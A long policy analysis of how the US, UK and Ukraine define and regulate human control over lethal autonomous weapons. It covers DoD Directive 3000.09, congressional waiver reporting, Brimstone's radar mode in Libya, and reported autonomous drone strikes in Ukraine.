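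In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons. In July 2026 Just Security wrote that it knew of no report that the military had authorised a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and of no official statement that it had not. One project it named, Whiplash, aims to produce armed autonomous jet skis. These could need senior review, depending on what they are designed to do without an operator.

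The directive's exemptions explain part of the early record. Phalanx and the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot defend crewed ships or bases under an operator's supervision, and they entered service long before 2012.

Offensive weapons need a different explanation. The United States may have had no weapon that could choose its own targets for an attack, as the Pentagon's 2018 roadmap suggested. But it could presumably have built or bought something like the Israeli Harpy, whose radar-hunting technology was about twenty years old when Carter signed the directive.

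The directive may also have discouraged developers from removing human control. A programme manager who needs approval from three senior officials, twice, with no earlier case to follow, has a good reason to keep a person selecting the targets. Some developers may have believed that the policy banned autonomous weapons outright, a mistake common enough in the press that the Congressional Research Service corrects it. If so, the directive kept people in control without anyone having to find out whether a weapon performed well enough to operate without them.

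A less flattering possibility is that developers built autonomous weapons and called them something else. A service could do this without lying, since drones such as the Altius can carry out a whole attack on their own but in practice wait for an operator's decision. The records of exemption decisions would help settle the question, but they are internal. If they list many weapons with unused autonomous modes, services have been avoiding the review, and if they list few, deterrence by the review or technical limits are more likely explanations.

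Deterrence seems more plausible than a lack of technology, at least for radar-hunting weapons, and there is no public evidence of deliberate avoidance. The record up to 2022 doesn't show how strict the review is, because if no weapon was submitted, officials had none to approve or reject. By the standard of the five questions, senior review was a condition stated in advance that nobody had tested.

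### What Congress now has to be told

Congress has responded to the secrecy with three reporting laws. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes them as building on one another. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual defence policy law.

- The act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, with the reasons.
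- The act for 2025 requires an annual report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver.
- The act for 2026 requires notice of each waiver within 30 days.

The U.S. Congress's *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* sets out the last of these duties. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, but the Pentagon may add a classified annex. The same section requires the annual reports to cover legal reviews as well. It applies to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon can't end the duty by issuing a new version under another number.

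Under these laws, Congress should know much more than it did in 2019. The public will learn less, because the reports go to committees and unclassified notices are not necessarily published. The public therefore still does not know whether the Pentagon has approved, refused or waived anything under the directive since 2022.

The waiver notices also don't cover exempt weapons, because those weapons need no waiver. If the Pentagon widened the exemptions, the number of waivers could fall to zero while the number of autonomous weapons rose. Congress would learn that the rule had changed, but it might not learn which weapons had become exempt.

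Basumallik and colleagues also note that the Pentagon must estimate how long a waiver will last but doesn't have to send a new notice if it extends the waiver. They suggest requiring one, along with regular updates on waivers that have no end date. This change would be easy to make, and it matters because a waiver that lasts for years is hard to tell apart from a permanent change in the rule.

### Does the directive keep a human in the loop?

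In June 2026, a Defense Department official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that, under the directive, a human operator had always been in the loop when autonomous capabilities were used.

The second claim is wrong if "in the loop" means that a person selects each target. The directive defines weapons that select their own targets, exempts some of them from senior review and gives a procedure for approving the rest. None of that would be needed if a person always had to select the target. The official may have meant only that a person launches the weapon and is responsible for it, which the directive requires. Or the official may have been describing current practice, and perhaps no American offensive weapon now selects its own targets.

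Horowitz's account is closer to the directive's text. He has described the review process as essentially a checklist of requirements that the Pentagon already imposes elsewhere, and he says clearly that the directive does not require a human in the loop. On this view, the directive mostly reassures commanders and allies that autonomous weapons must meet the same requirements as other weapons, with extra attention from senior officials.

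If he is right, an exemption or a waiver is less alarming than it sounds, because the ordinary testing and legal requirements still apply. Senior review would then add little to those requirements except the judgment of three officials, though that could still be valuable. Before 2003, nobody senior seems to have asked whether Patriot's known tendency to misclassify aircraft was acceptable over a crowded battlefield, and a review like this would have been a natural place to raise the question.

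Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, considers the directive inadequate. It wants meaningful human control over the use of force and regards the directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", as weaker. The two standards differ partly in timing, because a commander can exercise judgment an hour before an attack, when choosing where to send the munition, but control has to last until the munition strikes, or at least until it selects its target. Human Rights Watch also wants binding law rather than a US policy that officials can waive or replace.

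Horowitz and Human Rights Watch largely agree about what the directive permits, but disagree about whether human judgment before the launch is enough. The answer probably depends on how much can change between the launch and the attack. An hour after launch, a warship on the open sea will still be a warship, but a radar vehicle near a road could have parked next to a bus.

The directive also leaves out much of what happens before a weapon is launched. NOTUS reports that early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. If people chose that target from a list, the weapon was at most semi-autonomous and the directive would not have required senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would bring more of the targeting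 software under the rules.

### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which orders Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and requires an annual review. According to CSIS, the directive previously had no fixed schedule for revision.

The order calls for testing and for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it does not require Hegseth to relax human control. But it also calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a programme manager could easily see senior review as such a barrier. In January Hegseth had issued a strategy with the line "speed wins", in which he judged moving too slowly a bigger risk than imperfect alignment (an AI system not quite doing what its users want).

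The order's definitions allow a looser standard. It defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". Someone supervising an automatic weapon could meet that definition without selecting any targets. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, but gives no figure for it.

The order also cites no test results or other evidence that autonomous weapons have become safer since 2023. Its stated reason is that AI is changing quickly, which is a good reason to review the directive but not evidence that a condition for relaxing control has been met. The next version could be stricter. Congress has separately told the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, but that work isn't due until June 2027, about nine months after the deadline for the new directive. Assessments of the major systems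 aren't due until January 2028.

Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order with six questions (Gallego 2026). He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths, whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff assigned to reducing civilian harm. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. Testing against random errors would not reveal this problem, because the enemy would look for the rare conditions that cause a failure.

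Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. When NOTUS spoke to him the week after he wrote, he had not yet had a reply.

Horowitz was less worried, telling NOTUS that his team had written the 2023 version to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to put reliability first. Commanders have strong reasons to avoid weapons that fail, but the Army had the same reasons in 1991 and still came to rely on Patriot's automatic mode. Horowitz still wanted Congress to write into law the central role of people in decisions about force.

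Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said any policy in this field could be out of date in six months. If so, even an annual review is too slow. But a rule that the Pentagon rewrites every year is a weaker commitment, because a condition that blocks a weapon this year may be gone by the time the weapon is ready.

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether Hegseth issued a new version by then, or what it changed. If he did, the law gave him 30 days to explain the changes to the defence committees.

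### The defence bills for 2027

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would ban letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and would turn much of the directive into law. Liang describes the main requirements. Weapons would have to let people supervise them, intervene in or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. They would also have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

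Some of this is stricter than the directive. The hypothetical radar-hunting weapon, which operators cannot contact after launch, might pass senior review today. It would have difficulty meeting a legal requirement for supervision and manual control, unless the Pentagon persuaded Congress that a time limit counts as a way of ending an attack.

The register would help the Pentagon set an acceptable error rate, which is hard without a count of failures. Near misses are especially useful because they happen more often than deaths and testers can learn from them sooner.

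According to Liang, the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft keeps the flexible phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, as Basumallik and colleagues note, does not deal directly with waivers. If the Deputy Secretary could still waive the review, the new law would have a large exception. If not, the Pentagon would lose its way of acting fast in an emergency and might press for looser standards to compensate.

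The House bill would require less. Section 1513, listed in a House Armed Services Committee summary, would update the policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Basumallik and colleagues report that the Pentagon would have a year to make the update, which would have to preserve human responsibility for the use of force and include a way to identify the people who authorise, supervise and stop an attack. Identifying those people would be useful after an accident, but it wouldn't settle how much they must know or do beforehand.

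Both bills soon met opposition over matters unrelated to autonomous weapons. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before for the same reason. House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed bill on voter identification. These disputes left the stricter rules pending a vote, while the President's order had a fixed deadline.

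### A smaller testing office and a new command

The Senate draft would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. The cut is still a proposal, since Congress decides the budget.

The timing would still be strange. After 2003, DOT&E wanted Patriot tested among large numbers of aircraft, which the Army had not done. The 2023 directive also gives DOT&E duties that other offices would find hard to take over, such as setting standards for realistic tests and deciding when a software change calls for new ones. Software that changes every few weeks will need more of this work. The services could probably test their own weapons faster, as the Pentagon could argue, but they would be evaluating their own purchases.

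On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon is setting up to put far more autonomous weapons into service. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). Combatant commands normally direct forces in a region or for a particular kind of mission, while the Army, Navy and other services train and equip those forces.

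*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page plan for the command, dated 30 November. The Pentagon was to issue guidance to the armed forces by 4 December, consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of the month and send the President a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. The command is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing, senior review or human control. The Air Force's 2009 Flight Plan had a similar imbalance.

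A new combatant command needs approval from Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft bill would permit a similar command for robotic and autonomous systems. According to the memo, Hegseth will probably delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the necessary law.

Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which could allow it to develop and buy weapons as well as direct their use. Under the 2023 directive, the organisation that develops an autonomous weapon also tests it, decides whether to submit it for senior review and trains its operators. Combatant commanders have a separate duty to get senior approval before using or modifying weapons in ways that require it. A command that both developed weapons and directed their use would oversee itself at each of these steps, and the main outside checks would be the three signatures and the testing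 office.

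## Britain and the Geneva talks: how definitions moved the requirement

British ministers have made a firmer promise than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". In March 2013 Lord Astor, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons "will always—always—be under human control", according to *Armed Forces* (2013) in Hansard, Parliament's official record. Taken literally, that promise rules out relaxing control under any condition. In practice it depends on the definitions of "autonomous weapon" and "human control", and the government used its own definitions of both.

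### A machine that understands its orders

The British definition of autonomy dates from the Ministry of Defence's 2010 note on drone terminology, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. In it, an automated system follows rules set in advance, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and can choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. The ministry said such a machine would in effect be self-aware, and concluded that no drone in service or development met this definition. A machine following even very complex rules would, in its view, still only be automated.

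The Ministry of Defence kept this definition in 2011 and again in its 2017 doctrine, where it explained that its terms mattered because they were "tied to UK policy on the use of autonomous weapons". That year it also promised that Britain would not develop autonomous weapons, which it said did not exist and might never exist.

Hardly any weapon could meet this definition. The ministry classed Phalanx as automated. The Harpy drone would be automated too, because it cannot understand why its commander wants a radar destroyed. A more advanced drone might be ordered to destroy the tanks in a valley, then choose which to attack first and from what direction. Even this drone would arguably fall short unless it understood the purpose of the order, for example that the commander wanted to open a road and did not need a tank stuck in a ditch destroyed. Britain could therefore buy all three weapons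 and still say that it had no autonomous weapons.

Software that learns from examples fits neither category well. If a drone has been trained on thousands of pictures to tell tanks from tractors, nobody wrote the rules it uses and its output may be hard to predict, but it doesn't understand anyone's intent either.

The ministry's aim was reasonable, because manufacturers were calling all sorts of products autonomous and lawyers need to know whether they can predict a weapon's behaviour. But its definition covered only imaginary machines, so a promise not to build them committed it to very little. The campaign group Article 36 objected in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* that the definition left developers free to build weapons in which computers repeatedly choose the targets.

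The Ministry of Defence (2011) did not always use its own terms consistently. It described C-RAM, a land version of Phalanx, as fully automated in one passage of its note and as an autonomous weapon system in another. It also came close to stating a condition for relaxing human control. It wrote that a drone could lawfully fire on the basis of its own sensors if someone could show that the controlling system properly assessed the laws of war and obeyed the rules of engagement. The ministry expected the testing to be slow and extremely expensive, and it set no pass mark. It had "no intention" at the time of removing people from the chain of command over weapons.

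### What the person has to do

In June 2013 a Foreign Office minister, Alistair Burt, repeated Astor's promise and called it an "absolute guarantee" of human oversight. When an MP, Paul Flynn, asked him about an existing naval weapon that works entirely by itself once someone has set its parameters, Burt answered that setting the parameters "is the human element" (Hansard, 2013).

This is a very low standard. The Patriot battery that locked onto an American F-16 in 2003 would meet it because somebody had set the battery up beforehand, even though its crew had reportedly taken cover and left it in automatic mode.

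The government gave a stricter account in 2014. According to Article 36's *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control*, it said that in British operations a person assessed every target and authorised every weapon release. The table lists the main official wordings, with an interpretation of the minimum that might satisfy each.

| Year | Official wording | Least that might satisfy it |
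|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Human intervention in the "weapon command and control chain" | Someone orders the attack |
| 2013 | "Always" under human control | Someone sets the parameters |
| 2014 | A person assesses every target and authorises every release | Someone considers each target |
| 2017 | "Always" under human control | Someone sets "appropriate parameters" |
| 2022 | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Depends on the setting |
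| 2024 | "Appropriate human oversight" | Depends on the setting |

In 2018 the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence called the ministry's definition of autonomy "clearly out of step" with the rest of the world and wanted a new one within eight months, as Article 36's *Lords AI committee* reports. The ministry took about four years to change its policy. In 2022 it said it was unacceptable for a weapon to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The campaign group UNA-UK welcomed the end of a definition it considered close to science fiction. The new policy was an improvement because it applied to weapons that someone could build, but the ministry had dropped its old definition without adopting another.

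A second Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, complained about this gap in December 2023. It proposed defining a "fully" autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further action by its operator. The government refused in the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). It feared that campaigners would treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, which it called a threat to British defence interests.

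Britain had already backed an almost identical definition at the Geneva talks, in an American paper that Article 36 (2023) quotes. Backing a negotiating paper commits a government less than adopting a definition at home, but it makes it hard to argue that the definition was unclear or unworkable. The government objected mainly to what others might do with the definition.

In its 2024 response, the ministry explained "human involvement" as the influence people have on a weapon before use, through testing and training; during use, by setting its parameters and monitoring it; and after use, through investigations and software updates. It presented these as layers of protection that work together. Each is useful, but an investigation can only prevent later mistakes. The ministry also did not say which layers a weapon must have, so a weapon with excellent testing and thorough investigations might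 have nobody checking its targets.

In November 2024 the ministry issued JSP 936, its rules for applying its AI principles. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional development site, the British standard in those rules is "appropriate human oversight". Oversight sounds weaker than control, since a person can oversee a machine without being able to stop it in time. But the ministry had not formally given up "meaningful human control", and used that phrase in its response to the Lords that year.

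### Brimstone: one missile, two ways to choose a target

The Brimstone missile is a better test of British practice than any of these documents. Britain ordered it in 1996 to stop large numbers of Soviet-style tanks, and it entered service on Tornado jets in 2005. Lake's *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success* says the missile's radar could search for targets by itself, tell valid targets from invalid ones, and confine its search to a particular area. Precision Strike Association (2006) slides list "Autonomous / Fire and Forget" among the missile's requirements.

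A pilot could therefore fire several Brimstones at a column of tanks beyond the horizon and leave each missile to find a vehicle. This makes sense on an open battlefield full of enemy armour but is much riskier in a counter-insurgency campaign, where an enemy fighter may be driving one pickup truck among many. FlightGlobal (2008) reported that the fire-and-forget mode had been a challenge for military planners since the missile entered service.

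In 2007 the Royal Air Force (RAF) issued an urgent requirement for a weapon with a "man-in-the-loop" capability that it could use under restrictive rules of engagement. The manufacturer, MBDA, added a laser seeker to the existing missile. The crew could then point a laser at one vehicle, and the missile would home in on the reflected light. The RAF paid to tighten human control over a weapon it already had because the setting had changed.

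The self-guiding mode returned in Libya on 15 September 2011. NATO had located a large concentration of armoured vehicles near the desert town of Sebha. Two Tornados fired 24 Brimstones, with six from the first aircraft, twelve from the second and six more from the first. In *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011), the Ministry of Defence said this was the first time the RAF had fired a radar-guided salvo in action, and that earlier Brimstone shots in Afghanistan and Libya had used laser guidance. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire.

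This looks like a situational condition that was met. The missile's designers had always intended the radar mode for massed armour, and the RAF used it when it found massed armour. The next day, the ministry cited the concentration of vehicles as the reason, not a shortage of lasers or crews. The ministry had also written in its doctrine note earlier that year that some autonomous operation was probably already achievable where targets were easy to distinguish and there was little clutter, and had named Brimstone as a relevant source of data.

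By the five questions, the case is stronger than most but incomplete.

- The RAF's purpose for the radar mode was public beforehand, but the actual rules for using it were not.
- "A large concentration" is not a number, and the ministry did not state how far away civilian vehicles had to be.
- NATO's surveillance gave the crews evidence that did not come from the missile, though NATO was running the campaign and was hardly a neutral judge.
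- A bad answer could stop the attack. The RAF had relied on laser guidance for years while the condition did not hold.
- Control was easy to restore, since crews could go back to laser-guided missiles on the next mission.

The result of the attack is less clear. Seven or eight vehicles were burning, which leaves at least 16 of the 24 missiles unaccounted for. Some may have hit the same vehicle as another missile or destroyed one without setting it alight, and the ministry thought further vehicles had probably been destroyed or badly damaged. But it said this before the full damage assessment, and there seems to be no later public count. Even if all 24 missiles had gone to proper targets, the rate of wrong choices could still be as high as about 12%. The limit would actually be higher, because 24 identical missiles fired at the same place are not independent trials.

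So the condition for using the mode was met, but that doesn't show how accurate the mode was. The same was true of *Jarrett*'s Phalanx in 1991, although Brimstone's crews had more time to decide and no known victims on their own side.

The salvo is also hard to reconcile with the government's 2014 statement that a person assessed every target. People had assessed the group of vehicles, but the missiles apparently determined which vehicle each would hit. Under the Pentagon's directive, a particular formation can count as an operator-selected target, so the attack might be semi-autonomous. Brimstone also fell outside the British definition of autonomy, because it doesn't understand intent and the ministry didn't regard missiles as unmanned aircraft.

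### Control, judgment and China's five characteristics

In 2013 a UN investigator, Christof Heyns, called for national moratoriums on autonomous weapons. Britain declined, saying existing law was enough, but agreed that the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already bans blinding lasers, was the right place for the debate. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under that convention in Geneva since 2014. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

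Many governments and campaigners want a rule requiring "meaningful human control", a phrase that the advocacy group Article 36 popularised. Supporters usually mean that a person understands how the weapon will behave, limits where and how long it operates, and can judge the likely effects of each attack. According to The Cove, 42 states argued for this standard in a joint statement in September 2025. The United States prefers "human judgment", which a commander can exercise before launch.

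At Sebha, the difference between judgment and meaningful control might have been small, because a crew that knew the vehicles' location minutes before firing could claim both. "Meaningful human control" is also vague, since it does not specify how many minutes would have been too many, but it does draw attention to the time between the decision and the strike.

China, by contrast, accepted the idea of a ban but defined the banned weapons narrowly. In a 2018 position paper it listed five characteristics: the weapon is lethal, no person intervenes at any point in its operation, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that go beyond what people expect. In a 2022 working paper China used similar characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and left others to ordinary regulation.

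A weapon apparently needs all five characteristics to fall under China's definition. The radar-hunting munition that nobody can contact after launch would not qualify, because it looks for one type of target and does not learn. A weapon with the other four characteristics would not qualify if its maker added an off switch. Since the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons, a ban on this narrow class would add little. China's definition therefore has much the same weakness as Britain's old one, because a government can oppose every weapon it covers without giving up any that the government is likely to want.

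### The case for flexible wording

The British government defends the term "context-appropriate" by arguing that a fast defensive weapon at sea may reasonably need more autonomy than a weapon in a city. The way Brimstone was used supports this argument. A rule requiring a person to pick every target vehicle would have suited Afghanistan, but it would have ruled out the Sebha salvo, where the risk to civilians may have been low.

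The government also reasonably objected that the Lords' definition depends on what a weapon could do, whatever controls its users apply. A dual-mode Brimstone would count as autonomous because of its radar mode, even if the RAF used only the laser. If a treaty banned every autonomous weapon, the RAF would lose a missile it had modified to give people more control. But the committee had proposed only a definition, and a treaty could restrict the use of the radar mode without banning the missile.

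Noam Lubell, a law professor, gave another reason not to rely on definitions. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, he argued for principles that apply to any system, partly because problems can arise earlier in targeting, when software identifies an object. A definition limited to the weapon could miss those problems.

Nobody outside the ministry can tell when flexible wording has been breached. If a missile hits a bus, officials can say that the human involvement was appropriate and the missile malfunctioned, or that it was inappropriate and someone broke the rules. Neither answer helps the next crew decide what to do. In the Lords in April 2024, Lord Browne compared making policy without a definition to making a suit for a man whose measurements are secret (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024).

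Flexible wording would be easier to defend if the ministry published the rule for each setting. For Brimstone's radar mode, an illustrative rule might require surveillance of the whole search area within the previous ten minutes, no civilian vehicles seen inside it, and a search that ends within a fixed time. An enemy who knew the real figures could prevent an attack by parking a civilian vehicle beside his tanks, so the ministry could keep them secret and show them to a parliamentary committee. The committee could at least check that the figures existed and that crews had followed them.

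### The draft rules

Negotiators in Geneva have tried to compromise by using both words. A draft that the chair circulated in May 2025 referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It also covered limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an attack. These limits are more useful than the compromise phrase, because a commander can write them into an order and an investigator can later compare them with what the weapon did. But the draft left each government to choose the figures.

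The draft was also not certain to become law. In the mandate they agreed in 2023, governments asked the negotiators to report the elements of an international instrument to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in 2026, but left open what kind of instrument it would be. The United States and Russia have both resisted a binding one.

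## Ukraine: drones that finish the attack when the signal is lost

Unlike ship crews, who switch to automatic fire because they run out of time, drone pilots in Ukraine usually have enough time but lose their radio link. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, both armies have come to depend on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target while watching video from the drone's camera. Both armies also jam the video and steering signals. Trees, hills and buildings can block them too, especially when the drone drops low for the final approach. If the link fails during that approach, the drone will probably miss.

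### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance is software that flies this last stretch. A typical attack has four steps:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the front and finds a target on the video.
2. The pilot marks the target on the screen.
3. A small computer on the drone stores what the target looks like, finds it again in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture.
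4. If the link fails, the computer carries on without the pilot.

The simplest version, called pixel lock, follows a patch of the image, so a shadow or a row of trees can break the lock. Azhnyuk, a Ukrainian maker of guidance software, told the Kyiv Independent that his product recognises the target itself and can follow it through shadows and trees.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, puts the average target-recognition range in combat at about 1 km. It describes one kit, ZIR, that can work without its operator up to 3 km from the target. A drone flying at 100 km an hour covers 3 km in just under two minutes. If the link is lost, the pilot can't call off the attack during that time, even if a bus stops next to the target.

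With a drone that searches for its own target, a person sets the area and the types of object to look for, and the computer chooses what to attack. The Pentagon's directive would class such a drone as autonomous and one with terminal guidance as semi-autonomous.

The two kinds of drone can share most of their software, so an army could move from one kind to the other with an update. ZIR already detects possible targets by itself, and its maker wants it to search a zone and attack what it finds.

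In a middle case, the software proposes a target and the pilot accepts it. A soldier quoted in Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it", 2026), a Radio Svoboda report, says the AI can spot a target from a kilometre away and mark it with a square, while the pilot may not see the target at all. A pilot who accepts a target they cannot see is still in the loop, but cannot independently check it.

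### What the hit rates count

The most frequently quoted figures come from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The study drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, and its summary doesn't give the number of strikes behind either figure. Success meant landing within the "reasonable radius" that Ukrainian forces expected, not hitting an exact point.

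CSIS also reports that units can now use one or two drones per target where they once needed eight or nine. This fits the percentages, because at a 12% success rate a hit takes about eight drones on average. The drone counts may well be the same estimate in another form, so they add little evidence. Azhnyuk reports a similar rise, from 20% to 80%, but his figures are preliminary and come from one brigade that uses his products.

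Nobody seems to have published an independent trial. The improvement is still believable, because the software fixes a known cause of failure and the army wanted much more of it. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built. Breaking Defense reported an estimate by the CSIS study's author that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. The army uses up drones so quickly that it would probably notice if the software didn't work.

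The size of the improvement is less certain. If 40 of every 100 drones crash or lose their link before the pilot can mark a target, and 75% of the other 60 hit, the success rate is 75% per marked target but only 45% per launch. Comparing 75% with a manual rate counted from launch would exaggerate the benefit. Units that received the software first may also have had better pilots or easier targets.

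A bigger omission is strikes on the wrong target. Hitting a civilian van that the pilot mistook for a military one could count as a success. The table assumes that pilots mark the wrong object 2% of the time, whichever drone they fly.

| Case | Drones launched | Hits | Hits on a wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control, 15% hit | 1,000 | 150 | 3 |
| Terminal guidance, 75% hit | 1,000 | 750 | 15 |
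| Terminal guidance, used only until it matches the manual total | 200 | 150 | 3 |
| Terminal guidance, and 2% of locks also slip to another object | 1,000 | 750 | About 30 |

If the guidance never fails, a given hit is no more likely to be on the wrong target. But an army that launches as many drones as before will hit five times as many wrong targets and five times as many right ones.

Recognition software may not catch the pilot's mistakes either. CSIS lists civilian cars and minivans among the types of target ZIR can identify. There are military reasons to include them, since soldiers travel in such vehicles, but recognizing a minivan doesn't show who is inside.

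Ukraine could measure this better than most countries. By the rule of three, 3,000 checked strikes without a wrong target would put the error rate below about 0.1%. The army bought more than three times that many guided drones in its first large order. Checking the strikes would be hard, because a drone that has lost its link sends no video of its last seconds. A second drone would have to film the strike, and somebody would have to establish what the first one hit.

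### What officials said about the decision to attack

Mykhailo Fedorov has been the most prominent Ukrainian advocate of drone warfare, first as minister for digital affairs and then, for six months in 2026, as defence minister. In January 2023 he told the Associated Press that fully autonomous killer drones were a logical and inevitable next step. In the same report Yaroslav Honchar, an officer who had co-founded a drone group, said that military leaders prohibited such weapons and that Ukraine had not crossed that line "yet".

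According to CSIS, people still made the decisions to attack as of March 2025, although the military wanted as much autonomy as possible in everything else. In July 2025 Fedorov called autonomy "the next stage of warfare" but thought fully autonomous drones might be years away, RBC-Ukraine reported.

A year later, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times interview with Fedorov, reported that Ukraine had already tested, in strikes on occupied Crimea, a drone that chooses its own targets with no radio connection to a pilot. The drone had not gone into mass production. President Zelensky had recently dismissed Fedorov, who was therefore no longer speaking for the government.

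The official position seems to have changed much less. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukraine officially fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets without human involvement, and that it prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an interception. Read literally, this would ban the terminal guidance systems that Ukraine buys in large numbers, so it presumably means that AI may not choose the target. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* mentions talks about relaxing the ban.

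The exact scope of the ban is hard to establish. CSIS found in 2025 that no Ukrainian law or policy defined "autonomy" or "autonomous weapons system". An engineer would have trouble telling whether a drone that proposes targets, or one that picks among several vehicles in a marked convoy, was legal.

Ukraine has a formal process for adopting guidance modules. According to CSIS, officials classify them as separate components, align them with NATO standards and take them into official service, mainly so that the army can buy them faster. No public document seems to set a maximum rate of mistaken attacks, either for terminal guidance or for drones that search for their own targets.

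Training has also become shorter. According to CSIS, operators can learn the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, which it counts as a benefit because more soldiers can use the drones. Shorter training is a benefit for steering, but in Hawley's experience with Patriot, people who supervise automation need more training, and half an hour seems very little for learning when to distrust the software's choice of target.

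### Reports of attacks in which the machine chose

In 2023 New Scientist reported that Ukrainian Saker Scout drones had found and attacked targets without human help on a small scale, citing the company that made them.

In June 2026 another maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, described a deadlier case. He said that around mid-2024 Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Chasiv Yar in a "Terminator mode", in which they cut their own radio links, searched for targets and attacked. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that the drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered and killed two Russian soldiers.

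This evidence is weak. Kokhanovskyy sells drone technology, the government has not confirmed the test, and he spoke about it two years later. CSIS concluded from interviews it published in between that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, but it could have missed a single secret test. If the account is accurate, "everything" was a very loose instruction, because it made no exception for a soldier trying to surrender or a civilian who had stayed behind.

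Fedorov's statement about Crimea is stronger evidence because he had recently run the defence ministry. But he gave no details about targets or results, and he told the New York Times that he might join a company developing such a weapon.

The best-documented case is Russian. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, sets out the evidence that no person was steering it:

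- The drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
- Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. The one from the Zaporizhzhia strike was unencrypted, and they could see the terrain images it used to stay on course.
- Ukrainian experts said the code showed which types of object the drone had been trained to attack.

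The code is the most important evidence, because a missing antenna shows only that nobody was steering the drone, which is also true of one flying to fixed coordinates. Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have a vested interest in the story. Reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

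Despite the headlines, it is not entirely clear whether people or software chose the target. By Ukraine's account, Russian operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, and its software then picked what to hit there, probably a propane tank. The city's air defence commander told the New York Times that "machines are making decisions to strike", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts thought these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop. But if the petrol station was the target, people had chosen it, and the software chose only the aim point. The attack would then resemble the British Brimstone salvo in Libya.

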